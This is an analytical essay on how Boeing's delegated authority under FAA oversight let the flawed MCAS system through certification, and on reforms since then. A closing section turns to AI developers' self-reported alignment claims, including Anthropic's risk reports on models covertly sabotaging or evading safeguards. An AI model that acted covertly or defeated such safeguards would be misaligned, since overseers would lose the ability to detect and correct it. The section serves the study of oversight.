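Boeing had a larger part in the approval of the 737 MAX than Merck had in the approval of Vioxx, because some Boeing employees made official safety findings for the FAA.

### Who managed the authorised representatives

Before the ODA programme, each engineer the FAA appointed had a regular contact at the agency. The programme, fully in place by 2009, put the company in charge of these engineers. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 authorised representatives with little FAA involvement, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. A Boeing vice-president headed Boeing's ODA unit.

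Boeing managers and advisers also handled most communication between the representatives and the FAA. The agency let representatives contact its technical staff directly only to clarify an accepted way of showing that a design complied, because it wanted to spare the staff routine questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded in October 2019 that these layers kept representatives from raising concerns freely. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that the ODA had removed this check.

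The FAA office in Seattle that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was about one engineer for every 60 representatives, and the engineers also did their own certification work. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. The problems FAA inspectors recorded were often paperwork errors rather than threats to safety.

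By December 2015 the FAA had also found that some Boeing employees assigned to represent the agency were representing the company instead. That month Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases, most of them about known problems that it had not corrected. The settlement barred the two most senior people in the ODA unit from advocating for the company.

### What the FAA kept and what it handed over

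The FAA was supposed to keep any novel or safety-critical work for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), from an advisory panel that the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, puts the initial figure at 35 of 93. Both are roughly a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%.

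According to the Special Committee, the division of work between the FAA and Boeing changed as the FAA gained confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. The House committee calls the delegation excessive. A regulator may reasonably delegate more work as it learns more about an aircraft, so the size of Boeing's final share does not show that the delegation was excessive. It matters more whether the FAA understood the systems whose safety analyses it delegated, and it did not understand one of them.

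### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing was falling behind a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low, with only 17 inches between the previous model's engines and the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

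The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When pilots applied engine thrust in a MAX at a high angle of attack, the nose tended to rise further. In a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled, when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

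Boeing then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the aircraft's nose measured the angle of attack. If the reading was too high and certain other conditions held, the flight computer tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated without any action by the pilot and could do so repeatedly.

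The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single false reading could therefore make the computer push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version had limited power, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and used at least two sensors, while the MAX version relied on one. Pilots of the tanker could stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX they had to carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off its electric power with two switches.

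### Calling MCAS an addition to an older system

Airlines wanted a MAX that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive retraining. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots moving between versions of an aircraft, and Boeing aimed for Level B at most, which pilots can complete through lectures or a computer course. In a contract from December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract.

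In spring 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the meeting's minutes, presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser automatically. An authorised representative agreed.

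Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had hidden nothing, because its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system from regulators and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, but it objects to the motive and the effect. Boeing and the FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS. According to the international review, a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

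### The redesign of March 2016

MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds, in conditions rarely met on airline flights, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser has less effect at lower speeds, which partly justified the higher limit, but a false sensor reading could now move it much further.

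The MAX's senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, so airline crews would fly the MAX without being told that the system existed. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

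Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the change or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He told investigators that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

Knowledge of the redesign was also uneven within the FAA.

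| FAA office | Its role | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's ODA and delegated the certification work on MCAS | Learned of it after the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | Learned of it after the first crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Provided test pilots to check how the aircraft handled | Knew from taking part in the tests, but did not tell the other offices |

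Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version working in flight tests. This is consistent with the table, because the staff who saw it were not responsible for judging its safety analysis or the training. Boeing had not updated the affected certification plans, so the oversight office had no formal notice of the change.

The FAA then delegated approval of two safety analyses to Boeing. In April 2015 it had decided to keep control of the analysis that covered the stabiliser. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, eight months after the redesign, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls because it needed corrections, but authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The MAX received its amended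 type certificate on 8 March 2017.

More staff might not have been enough to catch the change. After the first crash, an FAA review found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system, or how it connected to others, from Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA's engineers did not work for Boeing, but they also needed documents that accurately described the aircraft Boeing was building to reach a different conclusion.

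### Four seconds and ten seconds

To rate how dangerous a failure would be, engineers have to assume how quickly pilots will respond. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would react to an unwanted stabiliser movement of this kind within about four seconds. On that assumption, a false activation of MCAS would be a nuisance that the crew could correct. Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged to Congress in May 2019 that MCAS should have been treated as safety-critical.

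Boeing rated a failure of MCAS "minor" if a light alerted the crew to it and "major" if none did, according to notes from a May 2014 meeting. The company had considered a dedicated light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but decided to use the existing Speed Trim warning light. Neither light would have warned the crew that MCAS had activated when it should not have.

Boeing had tested that failure in a flight simulator in November 2012. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", because by then the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing's internal requirements documents recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds and a slow one of more than ten.

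The simulator test showed that a few seconds could separate a manageable failure from a fatal one, and that even a professional test pilot could react too slowly. A single slow reaction cannot show how often airline pilots would be that slow. However, airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS, and who might be facing several other alarms, were less likely to recognise the failure quickly. The test took place more than three years before Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

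The ten-second result appeared in at least six versions of Boeing's requirements document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. Teal said he did not know about it when he approved the redesign. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents and said that no rule required it to share them. A duty of disclosure like the one drug companies have towards the FDA would have covered the result.

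Employees also raised other parts of the problem. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. After a June 2016 test flight in which a pilot struggled against repeated MCAS activations, someone in the ODA unit asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue and was told that they were not, although a pilot who kept countering MCAS might end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Boeing made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

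These exchanges resemble Morton Thiokol's discussions of the O-rings because engineers had identified the danger before the accident. But Boeing's engineers seem to have been less alarmed. They asked good questions and accepted reassuring answers from colleagues, whereas Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol warned his superiors in writing that a crew could die.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported in September 2019 that better methods for testing how pilots respond to failures probably existed, but that certification did not routinely require them. The weakness was in the FAA's rules as well as Boeing's work. Even an FAA engineer who checked the safety analysis could have accepted the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, since the figure came from the FAA's own guidance.

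### The crashes and the months between them

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly fitted refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-off switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches or the stabiliser's movement.

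The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for pilots on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the following day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. But in January 2019 the deputy head of Boeing's ODA unit wrote to the FAA that the reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training remained valid, and that the differences MCAS made did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

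On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon began giving false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

In both the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS. Poor repairs and incomplete records also contributed to the Lion Air crash. Some commentators blamed the pilots, but both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the two airlines had different safety records.

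A standard alert could have warned the crews that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because the software enabled it only with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. An authorised representative agreed to delay the correction until 2020, and Boeing told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. Elwell later explained that the FAA's safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX. Boeing had by then delivered about 200 aircraft that did not match the design on their type certificate.

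### The survey of Boeing's representatives

In November 2016, while Boeing was finishing the work to certify the MAX, it surveyed its authorised representatives about pressure from the company. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee.

The 39% is a share of the people who answered, not of all 1,500 representatives, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The committee writes in one place that these employees had experienced undue pressure and in another, more weakly, that they perceived potential undue pressure. Even the weaker claim is worrying, because the job depends on being able to refuse the company. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, both knew of the survey but told investigators that they did not consider undue pressure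 a significant problem.

The international review also found signs of undue pressure. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over pressure on its representatives, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept the response.

But pressure may not explain why representatives failed to tell the FAA about MCAS. The House committee documented four cases on the MAX in which representatives did not pass on important information, and acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules or guidance. Its other explanation is that the representatives took too narrow a view of their duties. They checked whether a design met the written requirements and did not report a worrying fact to the FAA if no requirement mentioned it, which an employee under no pressure could also have done.

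FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing as well. At least 13 of the agency's technical experts, four managers and a pilot objected that engine debris could cut the cable controlling the MAX's rudder, but senior managers accepted the design. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and they did so after the crashes, when Boeing was being widely criticized.

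### Where the official inquiries disagree

The inquiries differed partly because they had different purposes. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and set out to establish who was at fault. It concluded that Boeing had concealed important information and that the FAA had become too close to the company it regulated. The Special Committee spent six months interviewing officials, companies and unions. It described its approach as collaborative and its task as improving the process, not assigning blame. It judged the certification system effective and recommended improving it rather than replacing it.

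The international review was more critical of the FAA than the Special Committee was, but it concluded that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved and provides adequate oversight. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It recommended that the agency be more directly involved in safety-critical areas and ensure that representatives could speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The House committee also wanted stronger oversight and better ways for representatives to report concerns. Congress limited delegation in a December 2020 law, and the FAA has since withdrawn some of Boeing's powers and partly restored them.

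The clearest factual dispute is whether requiring a new type certificate, rather than an amended one, would have produced a safer aircraft. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed about this, and reported that the experts consistently said a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect".

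The Special Committee was probably right that a new certificate alone would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS. The process for amending a certificate concentrates on what has changed, so it should already have covered MCAS, and a new application could have suffered from the same incomplete documents and divided FAA offices. The committee's claim that the aircraft would have been no safer is much less certain. Newly designed airliners since 1982 have commonly had a system that ranks warnings by urgency, but Boeing persuaded the FAA that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Some experts think it would have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

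The other disagreements are mostly about emphasis. The House committee and Boeing agree that the FAA had heard of MCAS, but differ on whether Boeing had described it clearly enough. Although the Special Committee defended the amended certificate, it agreed with the other two inquiries that the FAA should examine how a change affects the rest of the aircraft and its crew.

The Special Committee supported its favourable judgment with the US safety record, citing a fall in deaths from 80.9 per 100 million airline passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This large improvement is weak evidence about the ODA because most aircraft flying in those years were designed before the programme existed, and the 2019 figure, like the record Elwell cited, leaves out the MAX crashes. The House committee argued that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed because an aircraft that complied with the rules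 had crashed twice. The crashes show that complying with the rules was not enough, but they do not show how much of the failure came from delegation and how much from the rules themselves.

Most delegated approvals over the decades have not ended in disaster, and even the House committee called two crashes of a new model within five months extraordinary. This history suggests that company employees can often make sound findings for a regulator. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) points out that the ODA was newer than the delegation behind most of that record. Boeing's version also gave the company unusually broad authority. The international review noted that letting a company accept its own certification plans did not appear to be common elsewhere.

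The FAA also certified Boeing's 787 under the ODA. The 787 had no fatal failure of this kind, but regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission. A former FAA engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that a colleague had warned managers that the battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA required one before the 787 could fly again.

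## How US regulators withdrew and restored some of Boeing's certification powers, 2019 to 2026

After the two MAX crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's design approval process, in which the agency had missed the flaw in MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. The FAA separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final sign-off for each finished aircraft. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, so its employees continued to make design findings for the agency. In July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to sign off finished aircraft, though Airways pointed out that this decision did not give it authority to approve its own designs.

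### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, did not end delegation. It authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists. That annual sum was about a tenth of the FAA certification branch's yearly budget, and a small fraction of what Elwell had said it would cost to take back all the delegated work.

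The act bars the FAA from delegating findings on a "critical system design feature" until the agency has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The term covers any feature whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, alone or combined with other failures. Applied to the MAX, the rule would have required the FAA to examine the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But the agency can exempt a task it considers routine, and someone must first recognise that a feature is critical. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, so an official who relied on the company's judgment might not have applied the rule.

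A manufacturer can also influence the validation. According to a Senate staff investigation summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The disclosure rules depend less on the manufacturer's own judgment. Another part of the U.S. Code now requires a company to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. The flight manual must also describe any such system, so the FAA could no longer agree to leave one out. The company must also report any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted. These reporting duties would have covered MCAS, the ten-second simulator result and the redesign of March 2016.

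A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with what a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing on its Southwest contract. Congress dealt with that financial motive more directly by banning discounts tied to the amount of training pilots need. The act also penalises individuals, but it mentions only those who knowingly make a false statement. *Division V*, a summary of the act from Senator Cantwell's office, goes further and says that a pilot who fails to disclose safety-critical information on a manufacturer's behalf will lose their airline licence. Under the statute's wording, a pilot who merely kept quiet might keep it.

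Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new authorised representative Boeing selects, and it can remove them at any time, according to the U.S. Code's rules on their appointment. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the representatives, and neither Boeing nor the agency may stop the specialists and representatives from talking to each other. This restores some of the direct contact that engineers had with the FAA before the ODA. Congress also deleted a clause, recorded in the notes to *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*, that had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's manual unless an inspection or investigation gave it reason not to.

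It is now illegal for a Boeing supervisor to harass or threaten a representative, or to assign other work that interferes with official duties. Representatives must report interference to an office inside Boeing, which investigates and informs the FAA. The act gives employees of manufacturers and their suppliers whistleblower protection similar to that of airline workers. It also bans bonuses to FAA staff for meeting certification deadlines. When a technical dispute goes to appeal, senior FAA officials must disclose any private contact with the company about it, a protection that FAA engineers lacked when their managers overruled them on the MAX's rudder cable.

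The act also requires a company that alters an existing airliner to assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot reaction times. Newly approved airliners must have a system that ranks warnings by urgency. In December 2022 Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting approval from that requirement, on condition that Boeing add other safety features, including a further check on the angle-of-attack readings.

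### The expert panel's findings

Congress gave the FAA 30 days to set up a panel that would review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated powers. The panel's charter dates from September 2022, more than 19 months after that deadline, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Review Panel*. The law called for 24 members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, along with two independent engineers. The panel could inspect Boeing's records and interview its staff. At least ten members had to endorse each finding, and at least 18 had to endorse each recommendation, so no single group could have imposed its own demands.

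The panel reported in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. According to Aviation News, it called the way Boeing had put its safety culture into practice "inadequate and confusing" and found that senior managers and other employees saw that culture differently. Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives to make retaliation harder, but managers could still affect representatives' pay and furlough ranking, according to pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. A supervisor could therefore still punish a representative without making a threat that anyone could report, three years after Congress made interference illegal. The panel also thought that Boeing paid too little attention to how people use its aircraft and gave pilots too little say in design.

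The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still at work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded that the plug was opened, so nobody knew it needed an inspection.

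The approved design included the bolts, so a better design review would not have led anyone to reinstall them. The FAA, not Boeing, had signed off the aircraft. It had taken away Boeing's sign-off powers for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) gives the impression that Boeing lost them because of this accident. A government check at the end of the production line had therefore already failed to stop an aircraft with four missing bolts. By that stage the cabin lining hid the plug, and nothing in the paperwork gave an inspector a reason to look behind the lining.

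The 2020 law allows a fine of up to $1 million for each aircraft that a manufacturer presents for sign-off knowing it does not match the approved design. The fine is little help when a company has lost track of its own work and does not know about the mismatch. The safety board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and faulted the FAA's oversight of Boeing's repeated record-keeping problems.

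Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* reports that the FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 new MAX jets a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, according to Avgeekery. Inspectors can find only some defects, but a production limit reduces a company's reason to hurry, because it can't earn more by building faster until the regulator is satisfied with quality. The limit probably had less effect at first, since Boeing built fewer than 38 MAX jets a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike.

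Pressure on representatives had not ended either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.14 million fine over problems in 737 production, according to Particle.news' *FAA Partially Restores Boeing's Certification Role for 737 MAX and 787*. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX the representative had judged non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

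### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing promised to pay about $2.5 billion, which included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for the airlines that had bought the MAX, and $500 million for the families of people killed in the crashes. Prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. They also charged the company's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

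The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the government planned to choose an independent monitor for the company. In 2025 prosecutors reached a new agreement that spared Boeing a conviction. It required $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending and replaced the monitor with a consultant Boeing would hire.

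O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request. He wrote that the agreement did not secure enough accountability, but that he had no authority to overrule the prosecutors. Some of the victims' families challenged the dismissal. The prosecution had cost Boeing a great deal of money, but no court had convicted the company or any employee. Boeing had not stood trial, where witnesses would have had to explain who knew what about MCAS.

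### Slower approval of new designs

The FAA approved the design of the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026. The review had begun in 2018, according to Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and cockpit alerts. On the original MAX, it had let Boeing approve the safety analyses that covered MCAS.

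The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first one in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*).

Closer scrutiny caused only part of these delays. Boeing also blamed the pandemic, and both versions had to wait for a new engine anti-icing system because the original could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. In late 2023, Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX 7 before this was fixed, relying on pilots to switch the system off in time. It withdrew the request a few weeks after the door-plug accident. The extra wait improved the design, since airline crews will not have to remember to prevent the overheating, but it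 also left airlines flying older aircraft for longer.

The 777X, a larger airliner that first flew in 2020, still had no approval in late 2026. In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described its certification as heading for another delay. The German article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reported that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had attributed the latest setback to the aircraft's engines, which were also waiting for certification. Nobody can tell from these three aircraft how many months the 2020 law added to certification.

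### Alternating weeks as a test of Boeing

While these design reviews continued, the FAA began to return the sign-off of finished aircraft.

| Period | Who issued certificates for the MAX | Who issued certificates for the 787 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
| From 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| From 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks |
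| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The FAA (2026) based the full return on eight months of results, in which it saw "comparable production quality findings" from the two sides. It did not give the number of aircraft or defects in its announcement, or explain how close the results had to be.

The comparison was still sensible, because it gave the FAA evidence before the agency made its decision, and the FAA could have stopped at any time. If Boeing's representatives had been passing aircraft that government inspectors would have rejected, the FAA should have seen fewer problems recorded in Boeing's weeks.

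But the two sides were inspecting different aircraft. What each recorded depended on the condition of the aircraft as well as the quality of the inspection:

findings per aircraft = defects per aircraft × share of defects detected

Similar findings show that Boeing's inspectors were about as good as the FAA's only if the aircraft were in similar condition in both sets of weeks. They do not show that either side was good enough. If each aircraft reached its final inspection with ten defects, and Boeing and the FAA each found three, their results would match, but each aircraft would leave the factory with seven defects. The missing bolts are a reason to doubt the FAA's own final inspection as a standard.

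Rare defects are even harder to compare. At the limit of 42 MAX jets a month, Boeing and the FAA could each have cleared about 170 in eight months. If one aircraft in 500 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts, there would be a 71% chance that none of Boeing's 170 had it, in which case a careless inspector would have the same record on that fault as a perfect one.

Boeing also knew which weeks it was responsible for and that the FAA would compare the results. It had a strong commercial reason to be careful, and federal inspectors stayed in its factories throughout. The results show that Boeing could inspect to the FAA's standard while the FAA was watching, but not that it will do so when deliveries are late after several uneventful years. A stricter test would have had FAA inspectors re-examine, without warning, a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had just cleared. Both sides would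 have judged the same aircraft, and Boeing could not have known which ones to inspect more carefully.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not reveal design errors, because inspectors compare each aircraft with its approved design, and MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design. If Boeing and the FAA had inspected aircraft in alternating weeks in 2018, both could have passed every MAX with MCAS on board. At most, a careful inspector might have noticed that the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work.

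### The argument over returning the powers

Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, argued that inspectors freed from the final sign-off could look for problems earlier in production. When the alternating weeks began, the FAA (2025) said that more inspectors would watch critical stages of assembly, study trends, and check whether mechanics were following the approved design. The door plug is good evidence for this approach, because an inspector on the factory floor might have seen the open plug or asked for the missing record, while the inspector at the end of the line had very little chance of finding the fault.

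The opposing argument is that the FAA is again trusting employees whom Boeing pays. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that staff in Boeing's ODA unit, which the FAA calls an independent group within the company, lacked adequate independence, and warned that reforms might not fully deal with undue pressure. The expert panel still saw room for retaliation in 2024. The alleged pressure to sign off a MAX concerned the kind of judgment that Boeing's representatives now make on every aircraft. The FAA also renewed Boeing's whole ODA for three years in May 2025, before the comparison had begun.

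Bedford is more convincing on where inspectors should spend their time, but his critics are more convincing on whether Boeing's representatives can refuse their employer. The main error in certifying the MAX was to let Boeing approve safety analyses of a system that the FAA did not understand. The decision does not repeat that error, because the limits on delegating such work remain in force. The risk in the factory is that the FAA gives up the final check without gaining a better one earlier in production. To show that it has gained one, the FAA would have to publish how many inspectors have moved to the assembly line and what they have found there.

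## What AI developers claim about alignment, and what outside reviewers found

AI developers, unlike Boeing's representatives, answer to no regulator when they make alignment claims. Most public evidence about whether their models are aligned comes from documents they write themselves and, since 2025, from a few outsiders they have allowed to examine those documents.

### From voluntary pledges to risk reports

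In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have their most powerful models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, and would report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Under these frameworks the companies would decide for themselves what level of risk was too high, and nobody could enforce either set of promises.

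Developers have mostly reported on their models through system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card gives test results and describes safeguards, but it often leaves readers to work out how the results support a judgement that the model is safe.

Anthropic tried to supply the missing argument in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The report was practice for an argument that Anthropic's own safety policy would require for more capable models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report.

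Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it fell below a level fixed in advance. That was candid, but it also meant that the report, unlike an application for a type certificate, did not have to meet a set standard.

Anthropic published its first full *Risk Report* in February 2026 and again rated the risk very low. In a report on a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risk low. The next full report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

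### The argument of August 2026

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Misalignment could cause a catastrophe only if a model had a harmful tendency and could act on it unnoticed, and the company's safeguards failed. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The report makes eight claims.

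| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have a strong ability to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
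| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately | Low |

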